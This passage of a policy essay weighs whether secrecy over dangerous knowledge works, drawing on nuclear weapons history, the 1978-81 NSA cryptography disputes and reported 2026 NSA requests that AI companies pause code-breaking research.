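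Models have improved a great deal since both tests, so filtering a fact out of the training data may not stop a capable model from working it out. But neither test is evidence that any model has derived a weapon secret. Outsiders could not easily produce such evidence, because they would need a clearance to know whether a model's answer was right.

The National Nuclear Security Administration could repeat the Livermore experiment with an AI model in place of the physicists. Testers would still have to avoid giving hints through their reactions, because if they rejected wrong answers until the model gave a right one, they would be supplying part of the secret themselves. Officials would probably publish as little about the result as they did in the 1960s.

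If models can derive such secrets, the biggest change is in who can get the work done. Frank thought the experiment needed unusually good physicists, whom a government has to find and pay. An AI company would sell the same ability to every customer, including people who could never have done the work or judged it. Those people would have trouble using the answers. Dobson and Selden had doctorates and years of study, and they still needed Frank to tell them that their design would work. A user who asks a model for a hundred designs may get a hundred plausible ones and have no way to choose between them.

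The government's methods for handling private discoveries would also work less well for AI. KMS knew what it had found and could ask for advice, whereas an AI developer doesn't read most of its model's output. A cabinet secretary or deputy can personally decide a case that comes up once in twenty years, but not every case raised by a product that answers millions of people a day. Officials would instead have to set rules in advance for whole subjects or whole models.

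In other ways, AI developers are like the companies that accepted control. They have investors, known addresses and often government contracts, and they need officials' goodwill. The government could probably persuade an American company to block a class of answers, as it persuaded KMS to sign a contract. It would have much less influence over someone running an open-weight model at home, who needs nothing from the government and is in much the same position as Hansen was. It would have as little power over a foreign developer as it had over the European centrifuge companies.

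Several companies also train models of similar ability on much the same public text. If one model can derive a secret, others probably can soon afterwards, and in 2026 two AI laboratories made sensitive discoveries in cryptography in parallel. Blocking the answer in one company's model would then protect the secret only until someone asked another company's model.

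## Whether secret knowledge or scarce material holds weapons back

Someone who got a correct weapon design from an AI model could still be far from having a weapon. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. Defenders of Restricted Data can credit secrecy for this, but over the same period governments also controlled fissile material and the equipment for making it, and many countries never wanted the bomb. How much secrecy contributed depends on whether the countries without weapons lacked the knowledge, material, equipment or desire to build them.

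### The case that material is the obstacle

The Department of Energy's 1992 working group conceded that much of the general technical information was already available to a country seeking its first weapon, and that nuclear materials and certain manufactured items were "probably the controlling factors". This concession carries some weight because the group wanted to keep weapon secrets. The group estimated that export controls had slowed Pakistan's programme by at least five years, and concluded that such controls might delay a first weapon more than classification does. A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment, complained that the embargo covered even "such small things as rubber O-rings".

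The size of the Manhattan Project's workforce supports this view. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a book of essays on technology, reports that 45,000 people were building the plutonium reactors at Hanford at the peak of the work. The design laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000.

The working group did not think export controls or secrecy was the main reason so few countries had the bomb. Several countries with the technical ability, including Canada, Germany and Japan, had chosen not to build one.

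Kemp (2014) goes further in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. After studying how twenty countries developed the gas centrifuge, he argues that nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest resources, and that access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. If he is right, political choice explains most of the restraint since then, though a country that can build one centrifuge still has to build many more and keep them running.

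Material and knowledge are also hard to separate, because making fissile material takes knowledge that Restricted Data covers. The working group thought that Iraq could well have had usable weapons before the 1991 Gulf War if it had obtained enough secret information early enough, for example about centrifuges. So secrecy about how to produce fissile material may have helped keep it scarce.

### The skill that documents do not carry

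MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designers also need tacit knowledge, practical skill that nobody can fully write down. They compared it to riding a bicycle, which few riders can explain. People learn it by practising, usually beside someone who already has it, so a spy can't acquire it by photographing documents.

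The wartime physicists underestimated how much engineering the bomb would require. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be easy once the material was available. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Most of the thousands who eventually worked at Los Alamos were needed for engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

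MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified subjects. The designers said that computer programs of up to a million lines still left out important physics, and that a prediction within 25 per cent of the actual explosive power was "pretty good". They said a trained physicist needed about five years to become useful as a designer and might need ten to become fully trained. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but could not. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

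From this, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented". If all design work stopped for perhaps two generations, everyone with the skill would die, and a later government would have to redevelop that skill even if it had the old documents.

One objection is that the designers had a motive to stress their own judgement. Governments were considering a ban on nuclear tests, and the designers could oppose it by arguing that computers were no substitute for experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised this problem themselves and reasonably replied that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and that the computer specialists did not claim their programs were enough.

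A more serious weakness in the historical evidence is that nearly every country that built a bomb had to produce its own fissile material at the same time, so we can't tell from the length of its programme how long the design work took. Other countries' first tests also all seem to have succeeded, which weakens the case that the skill is very hard to recreate. Most of the designers had worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error, whereas a country's first weapon can be larger and cruder. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted in a newspaper summary of their study, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly if they had the material.

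The best test of their argument may be the Livermore laboratory, which opened in 1952. It had access to Los Alamos's documents and to American stocks of fissile material, so it mainly lacked experience. Its first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device stayed standing, and it had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so its failures were partly due to ambition.

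Even if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, their argument gives limited support to secrecy laws. Classification is best at protecting documents, which on their account are the smaller part of the problem. Secrecy can still slow the spread of skill by stopping experienced people from teaching others. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for a CIA journal, notes that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to do such teaching. He thinks a lack of skill makes a programme slower and more expensive but won't stop it.

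### What spying gave the Soviet Union

In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report that a uranium bomb was possible. The Soviet government did nothing with it at first. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the secret police, suspected a trap.

The most valuable information came later from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. He told the Soviets important facts about plutonium, of which they had never had a sample, and in June 1945 he gave them a detailed description of the bomb that would be dropped on Nagasaki. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the Nagasaki bomb.

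The working group cited an estimate that espionage had saved the Soviet Union at least two years. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, says historians put the saving at one to two years. Nobody can check such figures, but Holloway agrees that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the spies, though more slowly. The crash programme took four years, so a saving of one or two years was large.

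The Soviet programme had a description of a working bomb, yet it surprisingly took slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat the calculations and experiments. Secrecy inside the project added to the problem. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, and he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

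Material was also a major worry for the Soviet leaders, who in August 1945 did not know where they would get enough uranium. Official figures put the workforce at more than 600,000 people by 1951, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. A Soviet team found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that it saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That is close to the lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying, although the uranium may not have brought the bomb forward by a full year.

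General Groves tried to keep uranium out of Soviet hands, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviets then found large deposits in their zone of Germany, so American control of material failed too. Some forecasts of when the Soviets would get the bomb were also wrong. In 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton said he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*.

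Kurchatov had promised a bomb by 1947. His team had to shut down its first plutonium production reactor for a year and had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If plutonium was the last thing to be ready, the stolen bomb design may have saved less time than the stolen facts about plutonium.

### What designs did for Pakistan and for Khan's customers

American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested. According to news reports that Dennis cites with some caution, in 1982 China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Pakistan still needed several years to master the design. One American official said that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". If the uranium reports are true, Pakistan had both a proven design and the material, which makes this one of the strongest cases for the importance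 of skill.

Khan had learned about centrifuges while working for a European enrichment company, and he later ran a network that sold the technology abroad. Iran bought centrifuge drawings and a few components, which let its engineers skip many difficult steps. Iran told inspectors that it had not accepted an offer of help making weapon components.

Libya bought more but achieved less. Dawn's *Network used net to diffuse knowhow*, citing an investigation by the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that Libyan officials met Khan in 1984 and resumed contact in 1995. Libya collected hundreds of centrifuges and tons of the material they enrich, but never put its programme into operation. In an earlier attempt, a foreign expert worked on centrifuges in Libya until 1992 without producing one that ran, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds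 New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that in the 1980s Libya also acquired designs for plants to handle nuclear fuel, though it said it never received the equipment. Libya is a difficult case for Kemp's claim that nearly every state could do this alone.

Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade* says that investigators also found blueprints for at least two types of nuclear weapon on computers belonging to Khan's Swiss associates. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete weapon-making system that Khan had apparently promised. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, so nobody knows what it might have managed with more time.

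The network's sales seem to have helped most in Iran, which had engineers who could use the drawings. Those drawings were for producing material, and no customer is known to have built a bomb from the weapon blueprints. But electronic copies of the blueprints are easy to pass on, and a future owner might already have the material that Libya lacked.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a country needs two years to design a weapon and eight to produce the material, and works on both at once. The weapon is ready when the slower task is finished, so the design could take up to eight years without causing any delay.

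| Invented case | Design | Material | Weapon ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| Secrecy doubles the design time | 4 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| Export controls add two years to the material | 2 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| The country buys stolen material at once | 2 years | None | 2 years |
| It buys stolen material, and secrecy doubles the design time | 4 years | None | 4 years |

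In the last two cases nothing physical delays the country, so every extra month of design work delays the weapon by a month. Likewise, if knowledge alone is enough to create a danger, secrecy that keeps people from that knowledge for a month delays the danger by a month.

The example leaves out the work of turning a design and a stock of material into a weapon, which can't be finished until both are ready. Practical skill matters a great deal at this stage. If the work normally takes a year and inexperience doubles that, the weapon is delayed by a year no matter how long the material took.

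In real programmes the two tasks can also finish close together. Britain's designers, some of whom had worked at Los Alamos, spent the year before their 1952 test solving problems with both the weapon's components and the plutonium supply. A leaked solution to one of those problems might have saved them time, though it could not have in the first case in the table.

Knowledge becomes more important once a country has material and a working atomic bomb. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 but no hydrogen bomb until 1968. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a scientist in the French programme, wrote that the hydrogen bomb secret published by *The Progressive* would have saved France several years. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees also seemed more confident that written knowledge was enough for the part that turns an atomic bomb into a hydrogen bomb. The government may have chosen one of the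 better cases for secrecy in 1979, although the secret would have helped only the few countries that could already build an atomic bomb.

### Sorting AI outputs by what remains to be done

The same reasoning can be applied to what an AI model tells its users. The danger of an answer depends partly on how much physical work a user still has to do after reading it:

- **A first nuclear weapon design** leaves most users with no fissile material. Withholding it delays them only if they have some other way to get the material quickly, such as theft.
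- **Help with enriching uranium** still leaves a plant to build, but may shorten the slowest part of the work.
- **Advice on an advanced weapon** could save years for a government that already has atomic bombs, though it would probably still want to test the result.
- **Help with a biological weapon** leaves laboratory work to do, but nothing on the scale of Hanford.
- **A working attack on computer systems or a cipher** may need little more than a computer.

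These categories can shift as machines take over skilled work. Dennis gives the example of a standard method for copying DNA, which once depended on a technician with "golden hands" and now needs only a machine that laboratories can buy. An AI model that helps a user find out why an experiment failed might replace some of the advice of an experienced colleague. But models learn largely from what people have recorded, and MacKenzie and Spinardi described skills that the designers had been unable to write down. American designers also would not use a new computer program until it had correctly predicted the results of past nuclear tests. An outsider with a program written by AI would not have those results to check it against.

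The apparent success of nuclear secrecy may therefore be due largely to controls on material and to governments' decisions not to build weapons. An AI developer that blocks nuclear weapon designs copies the part of nuclear policy that probably did least to delay a first bomb. Blocking them may still be worthwhile, since the public loses little and someone might one day steal the material for a bomb. Secrecy matters much more for knowledge that is dangerous by itself, but the nuclear record is poor evidence that such secrecy would last, because nuclear secrecy always had a physical barrier behind it.

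## Whether the rule can be carried to another field: cryptography in 1978 to 1981 and in 2026

In cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes, knowledge can be dangerous by itself. American officials have twice considered controls on such knowledge similar to those on nuclear ideas, first in the late 1970s, when it came from university researchers, and again in 2026, when it came from AI models.

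The National Security Agency (NSA) was at the centre of both disputes. It breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, and for its first 25 years it had little outside competition. That changed in the 1970s, when banks and companies began sending confidential data between computers. In 1976 and 1977 researchers at Stanford and MIT published the first methods of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages over an open line. One of these methods, RSA, still protects much of the internet.

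### The order against George Davida

In April 1978 the government forbade George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, to disclose his own invention, a cipher device that kept intruders out of computers. Davida had applied for a patent, and the NSA had asked for a secrecy order on the application.

The NSA was using the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Patent Office staff screen every application and show the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, violating the order could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

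Few private inventors received such an order. In fiscal year 1979 the Patent Office took in 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 orders. Of the 243 applications under orders, 200 already had classification markings when they arrived, mostly because they came from the government or its contractors. The other 43 were unmarked, about one in 2,500 of all applications that year.

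Inventors who received a secrecy order had little recourse. The House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors could ask for compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945 and had denied ten of them. Orders were meant to lapse unless an agency renewed them each year, but President Truman's emergency proclamation of 1950 kept them in force without review until March 1979.

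The Act covers private ideas, as the government says the Restricted Data rule does, but only when the inventor seeks a patent. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, said there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if Davida had simply published in a journal. The Act therefore gave the NSA no power over researchers who wanted to publish without seeking a patent, and the agency worried about them most.

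The order against Davida did not last. After the press took up his case, a panel of senior NSA staff found that the material was already in the open literature. Inman blamed middle managers, but the House committee rejected this excuse because the Act makes the head of the agency responsible. Inman had personally approved another order that year, on a radio voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and three others, although his reviewers disagreed about it. By March 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, six on inventions from the 1930s and one from 1967, so it had given up both the Davida and Nicolai orders.

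### Inman's request for more power

In October 1978 Inman gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. He indicated that the agency would like authority similar to what the Atomic Energy Act gave officials over nuclear research.

He explained why in a speech the following January. Academics might rediscover the NSA's methods of breaking foreign codes and publish them, and foreign governments would then improve their codes. Academics might also work out the principles behind the American government's cipher machines, which would help others attack them. Better security at the NSA could not prevent either, because the academics would be making these discoveries independently.

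Inman proposed much narrower controls than the nuclear ones, covering only a "central core" of critical information. The government would have had to prove its case, get approval from a court and compensate anyone who lost money. Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, his plan would have left the field open except where officials could justify a restriction.

He also admitted that policing ideas would be extremely difficult, and told Congress in March 1980 that regulation would not work unless the researchers agreed to it. He added that none of the ideas academics had published so far were new to the government. In 1997 Britain disclosed that its own code agency had secretly discovered public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, including the equivalent of RSA in 1973. The British kept the secret, but this made no difference because the Americans found the same method four years later.

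Davida, who testified beside Inman, argued against controls. He said officials could not restrict applications and leave theory alone, because a microprocessor could turn an abstract idea into a working cipher machine almost overnight. This also helps to explain the NSA's anxiety, since a new cipher doesn't need a factory or a scarce material.

### Pressure without a law

The NSA had tried other ways to gain influence. In April 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The foundation had already found that no such directive covered research. The officials said they "would have to get a law passed". That July an NSA employee wrote to an engineers' association, warning that scientists who discussed their work could be prosecuted under export law. A Senate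 committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

In August 1980 the foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's three inventors, that it would not fund parts of his research because the NSA wanted to pay for them. Adleman said he would not take the agency's money, and wondered what would happen if the NSA tried to classify his results and he refused. His worry was reasonable, because the Atomic Energy Commission had used contracts to control companies it was not sure it could regulate.

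Government lawyers disagreed about how far existing law went. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they imposed a prior restraint on private scientists' cryptographic ideas. It thought a requirement to submit papers for review might be acceptable if the guidelines were precise and the author had procedural safeguards. Inman and the Defense Department's lawyers rejected the advice.

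The House committee sided with the researchers in December 1980. It found no law, policy or regulation behind the NSA's claims to control public research, and "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified. It also warned that regulation or agreement might make them so if Congress did not intervene.

### The voluntary review of 1981

By then Inman was seeking an agreement. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education had set up a Public Cryptography Study Group made up of academics and an NSA representative. In February 1981 the group recommended trying a voluntary system of review as an experiment.

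Under this system, the NSA would say what kinds of papers it wanted to see, and authors could send it their manuscripts before publication. If the agency objected to a passage, it would ask for a change and explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a five-member advisory committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The committee could only make recommendations, and the author and the journal remained free to publish.

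Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that the restraints were unnecessary and would harm research. The House committee had its own doubts while the group was still working. The public members had accepted "on faith" that open research threatened national security, and by mid-September 1980 nobody had given them the Justice Department's opinion, which was more than two years old.

The arrangement resembled the physicists' voluntary silence about fission in 1940, but the physicists had shared the government's fear of a German bomb, while many cryptographers did not think their work was dangerous. Academic cryptography grew rapidly in the 1980s, so the review did not stop the field. It is much harder to judge from outside whether the review kept anything harmful out of print.

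In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) recalls that the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys government agencies would have held, in 1993 but later abandoned it after strong opposition and the discovery of a serious flaw. The government also restricted exports of strong encryption software during the 1990s, but had largely given up by 2000.

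### What the companies and the government confirmed in 2026

The second dispute began with discoveries at two AI companies. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies had promptly told the government, and they said the public faced no immediate threat.

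The government had issued its warning three days earlier, on 2 December, when the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography to protect national security systems. These newer methods rest on different mathematics, which researchers chose to withstand future quantum computers. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the newer methods do not share the weaknesses that the models found. Also on 2 December, eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to speed up the change (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

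Neither laboratory has named the affected systems. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, came closest when he confirmed that his company had been briefed and advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another widely used public-key method, could be at risk. The findings are separate from Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography, which were published at about the same time. The two are easy to confuse because several of the new standards are based on lattices.

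Every capable laboratory in the world learned from the warning that there was something to find, as with the first atomic bomb. Officials could hardly avoid revealing this, because people won't replace a working system at great expense unless they are told that something is wrong with it. The companies withheld their methods and the exact timing of their discoveries, which would be much more useful to an attacker.

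### What rests on anonymous sources

Reports that the government had asked AI companies to halt research came out over about a week. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from the mathematics of code-breaking, and the New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause.

Two fuller accounts followed on 6 December. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, though VandeHei could not tell whether all of them did.

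Reuters was more definite. Its story, which appears in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Google's work had come almost to a standstill in November. One of the sources said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The same people described rules that the NSA was considering and had shown to the companies:

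- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking.
- Commercial AI users would have less ability to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) goes further than Reuters could confirm, describing the NSA's action as a directive that would also cut academics off from AI tools.

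The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It said it was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people. The NSA denied the general charge, but its statement could be consistent with a pause on one sensitive subject, and the quoted parts don't mention the pauses or the proposed rules.

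The pauses probably happened in some form. Several news organisations reported the request. When Reuters asked OpenAI about it, the company neither confirmed nor denied it and pointed to the joint statement, which does not mention a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that deciding "who sees what when" in such research was a choice the government "correctly has decided they get to make", which makes it unlikely that the companies acted entirely on their own. The evidence for the proposed rules is weaker because it comes from two people who spoke to one news agency, and proposals often change.

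### How the proposals compare with Restricted Data

| | Restricted Data | Reported proposals for AI cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The Atomic Energy Act | Nobody has publicly identified one |
| Private findings | Secret from creation, on the government's reading | The NSA sees significant ones first; what it could do next is unclear |
| Private researchers | Officials have relied on contracts and permits to make them accept security rules | Clearances for sensitive work in the AI industry |
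| Ordinary users | May not pass on the data if they have reason to expect harm | Limits on what commercial AI models will help them find |

The clearance proposal would go further than officials have managed to with nuclear research, where clearances went to people who worked under contract or wanted to see official data. A company's mathematicians would need a clearance to study a problem that their employer's model had raised, even though no secret information was involved. Reuters notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

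A first look for the NSA resembles the 1981 review, except that a company might have no right to refuse. The Justice Department's old advice suggests that a compulsory review could be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper safeguards. None of the reports mentions either. A first look also does not settle what happens afterwards, and the NSA could use a weakness to read foreign messages until someone fixed it.

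The companies have already accepted part of the last proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, much as Anthropic did with its nuclear classifier. Blocking warhead questions does the public almost no harm, but blocking questions about attacks on ciphers would also hinder people who test ciphers for a living, because they ask the same questions as people who want to break them.

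Existing law gives the NSA only partial support. It is a crime to disclose classified information about codes, but someone must first classify it, and presidential orders on secrecy apply to information that the government owns or controls. The Invention Secrecy Act still depends on a patent application. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) explains that a 2026 executive order told federal agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers. That power covers the government's own assessments, not a company's research. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), but under a programme that companies join voluntarily.

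Export law is a more promising route, and the Commerce Department had already used it against Anthropic in June. But its exemption for published information would make it a poor tool for stopping a paper's publication, and in 1978 the Justice Department objected on constitutional grounds to using it that way.

The NSA may not need any of these laws while the companies cooperate, since a request may work as well as an order. VandeHei compares the agency's hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to a "secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government and companies have handled encryption. When a company complies with a private request, the courts have nothing to review and outsiders cannot tell what it has agreed to withhold, whereas Restricted Data has a published definition.

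One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers feared the government would classify their work and forbid them to see it. The oddest consequence of the nuclear rule is similar, in that a physicist might have no right to possess her own design. *Science* reported in 1978 that American officials had once classified a lecture by a Soviet citizen under the Atomic Energy Act, which is a partial precedent for what the cryptographers feared.

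The effect on AI companies could be large, because they employ foreign experts all over the world. They would have to seek exemptions or limit important research to American staff. The Manhattan Project faced the same choice and relied on foreign-born scientists such as Fermi and Bethe, but it also accepted Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union. Excluding foreigners would reduce the risk of spying, but it might also remove some of the people most likely to find the next weakness.

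### Finding a flaw also helps the defence

Learning how to build a hydrogen bomb does not teach a country how to survive one, but discovering a weakness in a cipher can help both attackers and defenders. An attacker can use the weakness to read messages or forge signatures, while the people who run the system can replace the cipher. The weakness exists whether or not anyone has announced it, so defenders who don't know about it are still vulnerable.

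Cryptographers usually cannot prove that a cipher is secure, so they publish it, invite others to attack it, and trust it more the longer it survives. Anthropic and OpenAI give this as a reason for testing their models on cryptography before release. If researchers stopped attacking the new post-quantum methods, the world would be moving to systems that fewer people had checked.

This is also Castro's main objection. He works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, and argues that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. He also gives a reason to distrust the NSA as gatekeeper. Leaks in 2013 exposed its secret efforts to undermine cryptographic protections, including by influencing an official standard for generating keys. The government's standards agency later withdrew that standard.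 Because the NSA both breaks codes and protects them, it will sometimes want a weakness to stay in place.

The defensive argument is weaker in the short term. An attacker can use a flaw within days of learning about it, while a bank or a government department may need years to replace its encryption. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem first, do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. In the meantime, publishing the details would help attackers more than defenders, who already know what they have to do. It is therefore sensible to withhold the method while warning everyone to change systems, much as security researchers routinely do with software flaws.

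Replacing the encryption cannot protect old messages, either. Spies can copy encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they learn how, and the NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries were already collecting it. For those messages, a secret attack is less harmful than a public one while their contents still matter.

So the defensive value of a discovery is a strong argument against stopping research, which is what the reported pauses do, but a much weaker one against keeping a particular result secret for a time.

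### What two separate discoveries suggest

If two laboratories found weaknesses without help from each other, a third could probably do the same. Two groups also discovered public-key cryptography independently in the 1970s, one of them working in secret. Because AI companies train similar models on similar text, their discoveries may come even closer together.

The joint statement doesn't specify whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, but either answer would count against lasting secrecy. Suppose, as an invented example, that each company found four. If three of them were the same, a simple estimate of the total number within reach is four times four divided by three, or about five. The two companies would then have found most of them, and another laboratory would probably find the same ones. If only one was the same, the estimate rises to sixteen, and another laboratory would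 have many left to discover. The method assumes that all the weaknesses are equally easy to find, which is surely wrong, so these figures only illustrate the reasoning.

Both companies are American, have enormous computing power and recruit from the same small group of researchers, so their success is only moderate evidence about what a laboratory in another country could do. According to VandeHei, the companies also thought that actually breaking encryption would take much more computing. If so, the need for computing power may provide some of the physical barrier that scarce fissile material provides for nuclear weapons, and rivals with less computing power would take longer.

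One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had cost Anthropic nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the company had given up about two-thirds of its lead. But a general lead in AI may not mean an equal lead in code-breaking, and the source seems to have disliked the pause.

### Who should decide

Altman called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and a special case, because the government has a strong interest in encryption. A good argument for treating it as a special case is that a company can't tell from its own discovery which secret systems depend on the affected cipher, what foreign spies already know, or how much recorded traffic is at risk. The NSA knows more about all three and has more experience with cryptography than any other federal agency.

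The risk of theft is the best reason to pause the research as well as hide the results. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it. A finding nobody has made cannot be stolen, so a pause makes sense if stealing the work from the laboratories is easier than solving the problem independently. The pause should then last until the laboratories improve their security, though it would not stop a rival from making progress on its own.

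The critics have that rival in mind. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, wrote in *Fortune* that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval in their joint statement, which would be odd if they had stopped such research at the government's request. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would freely do the work that Americans could not.

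Soghoian is very probably right about a monopoly, and the history of RSA supports him. But officials may need only a delay. Nuclear secrecy has no natural end, since a warhead design stays dangerous for as long as people can build warheads. A weakness in an old cipher loses most of its value once people stop using the cipher, though it can still expose old messages. Six months of secrecy would be valuable if organisations used them to change systems, and on that view the rules should have an expiry date tied to the migration. None of the published accounts of the NSA's proposals mentions an expiry date.
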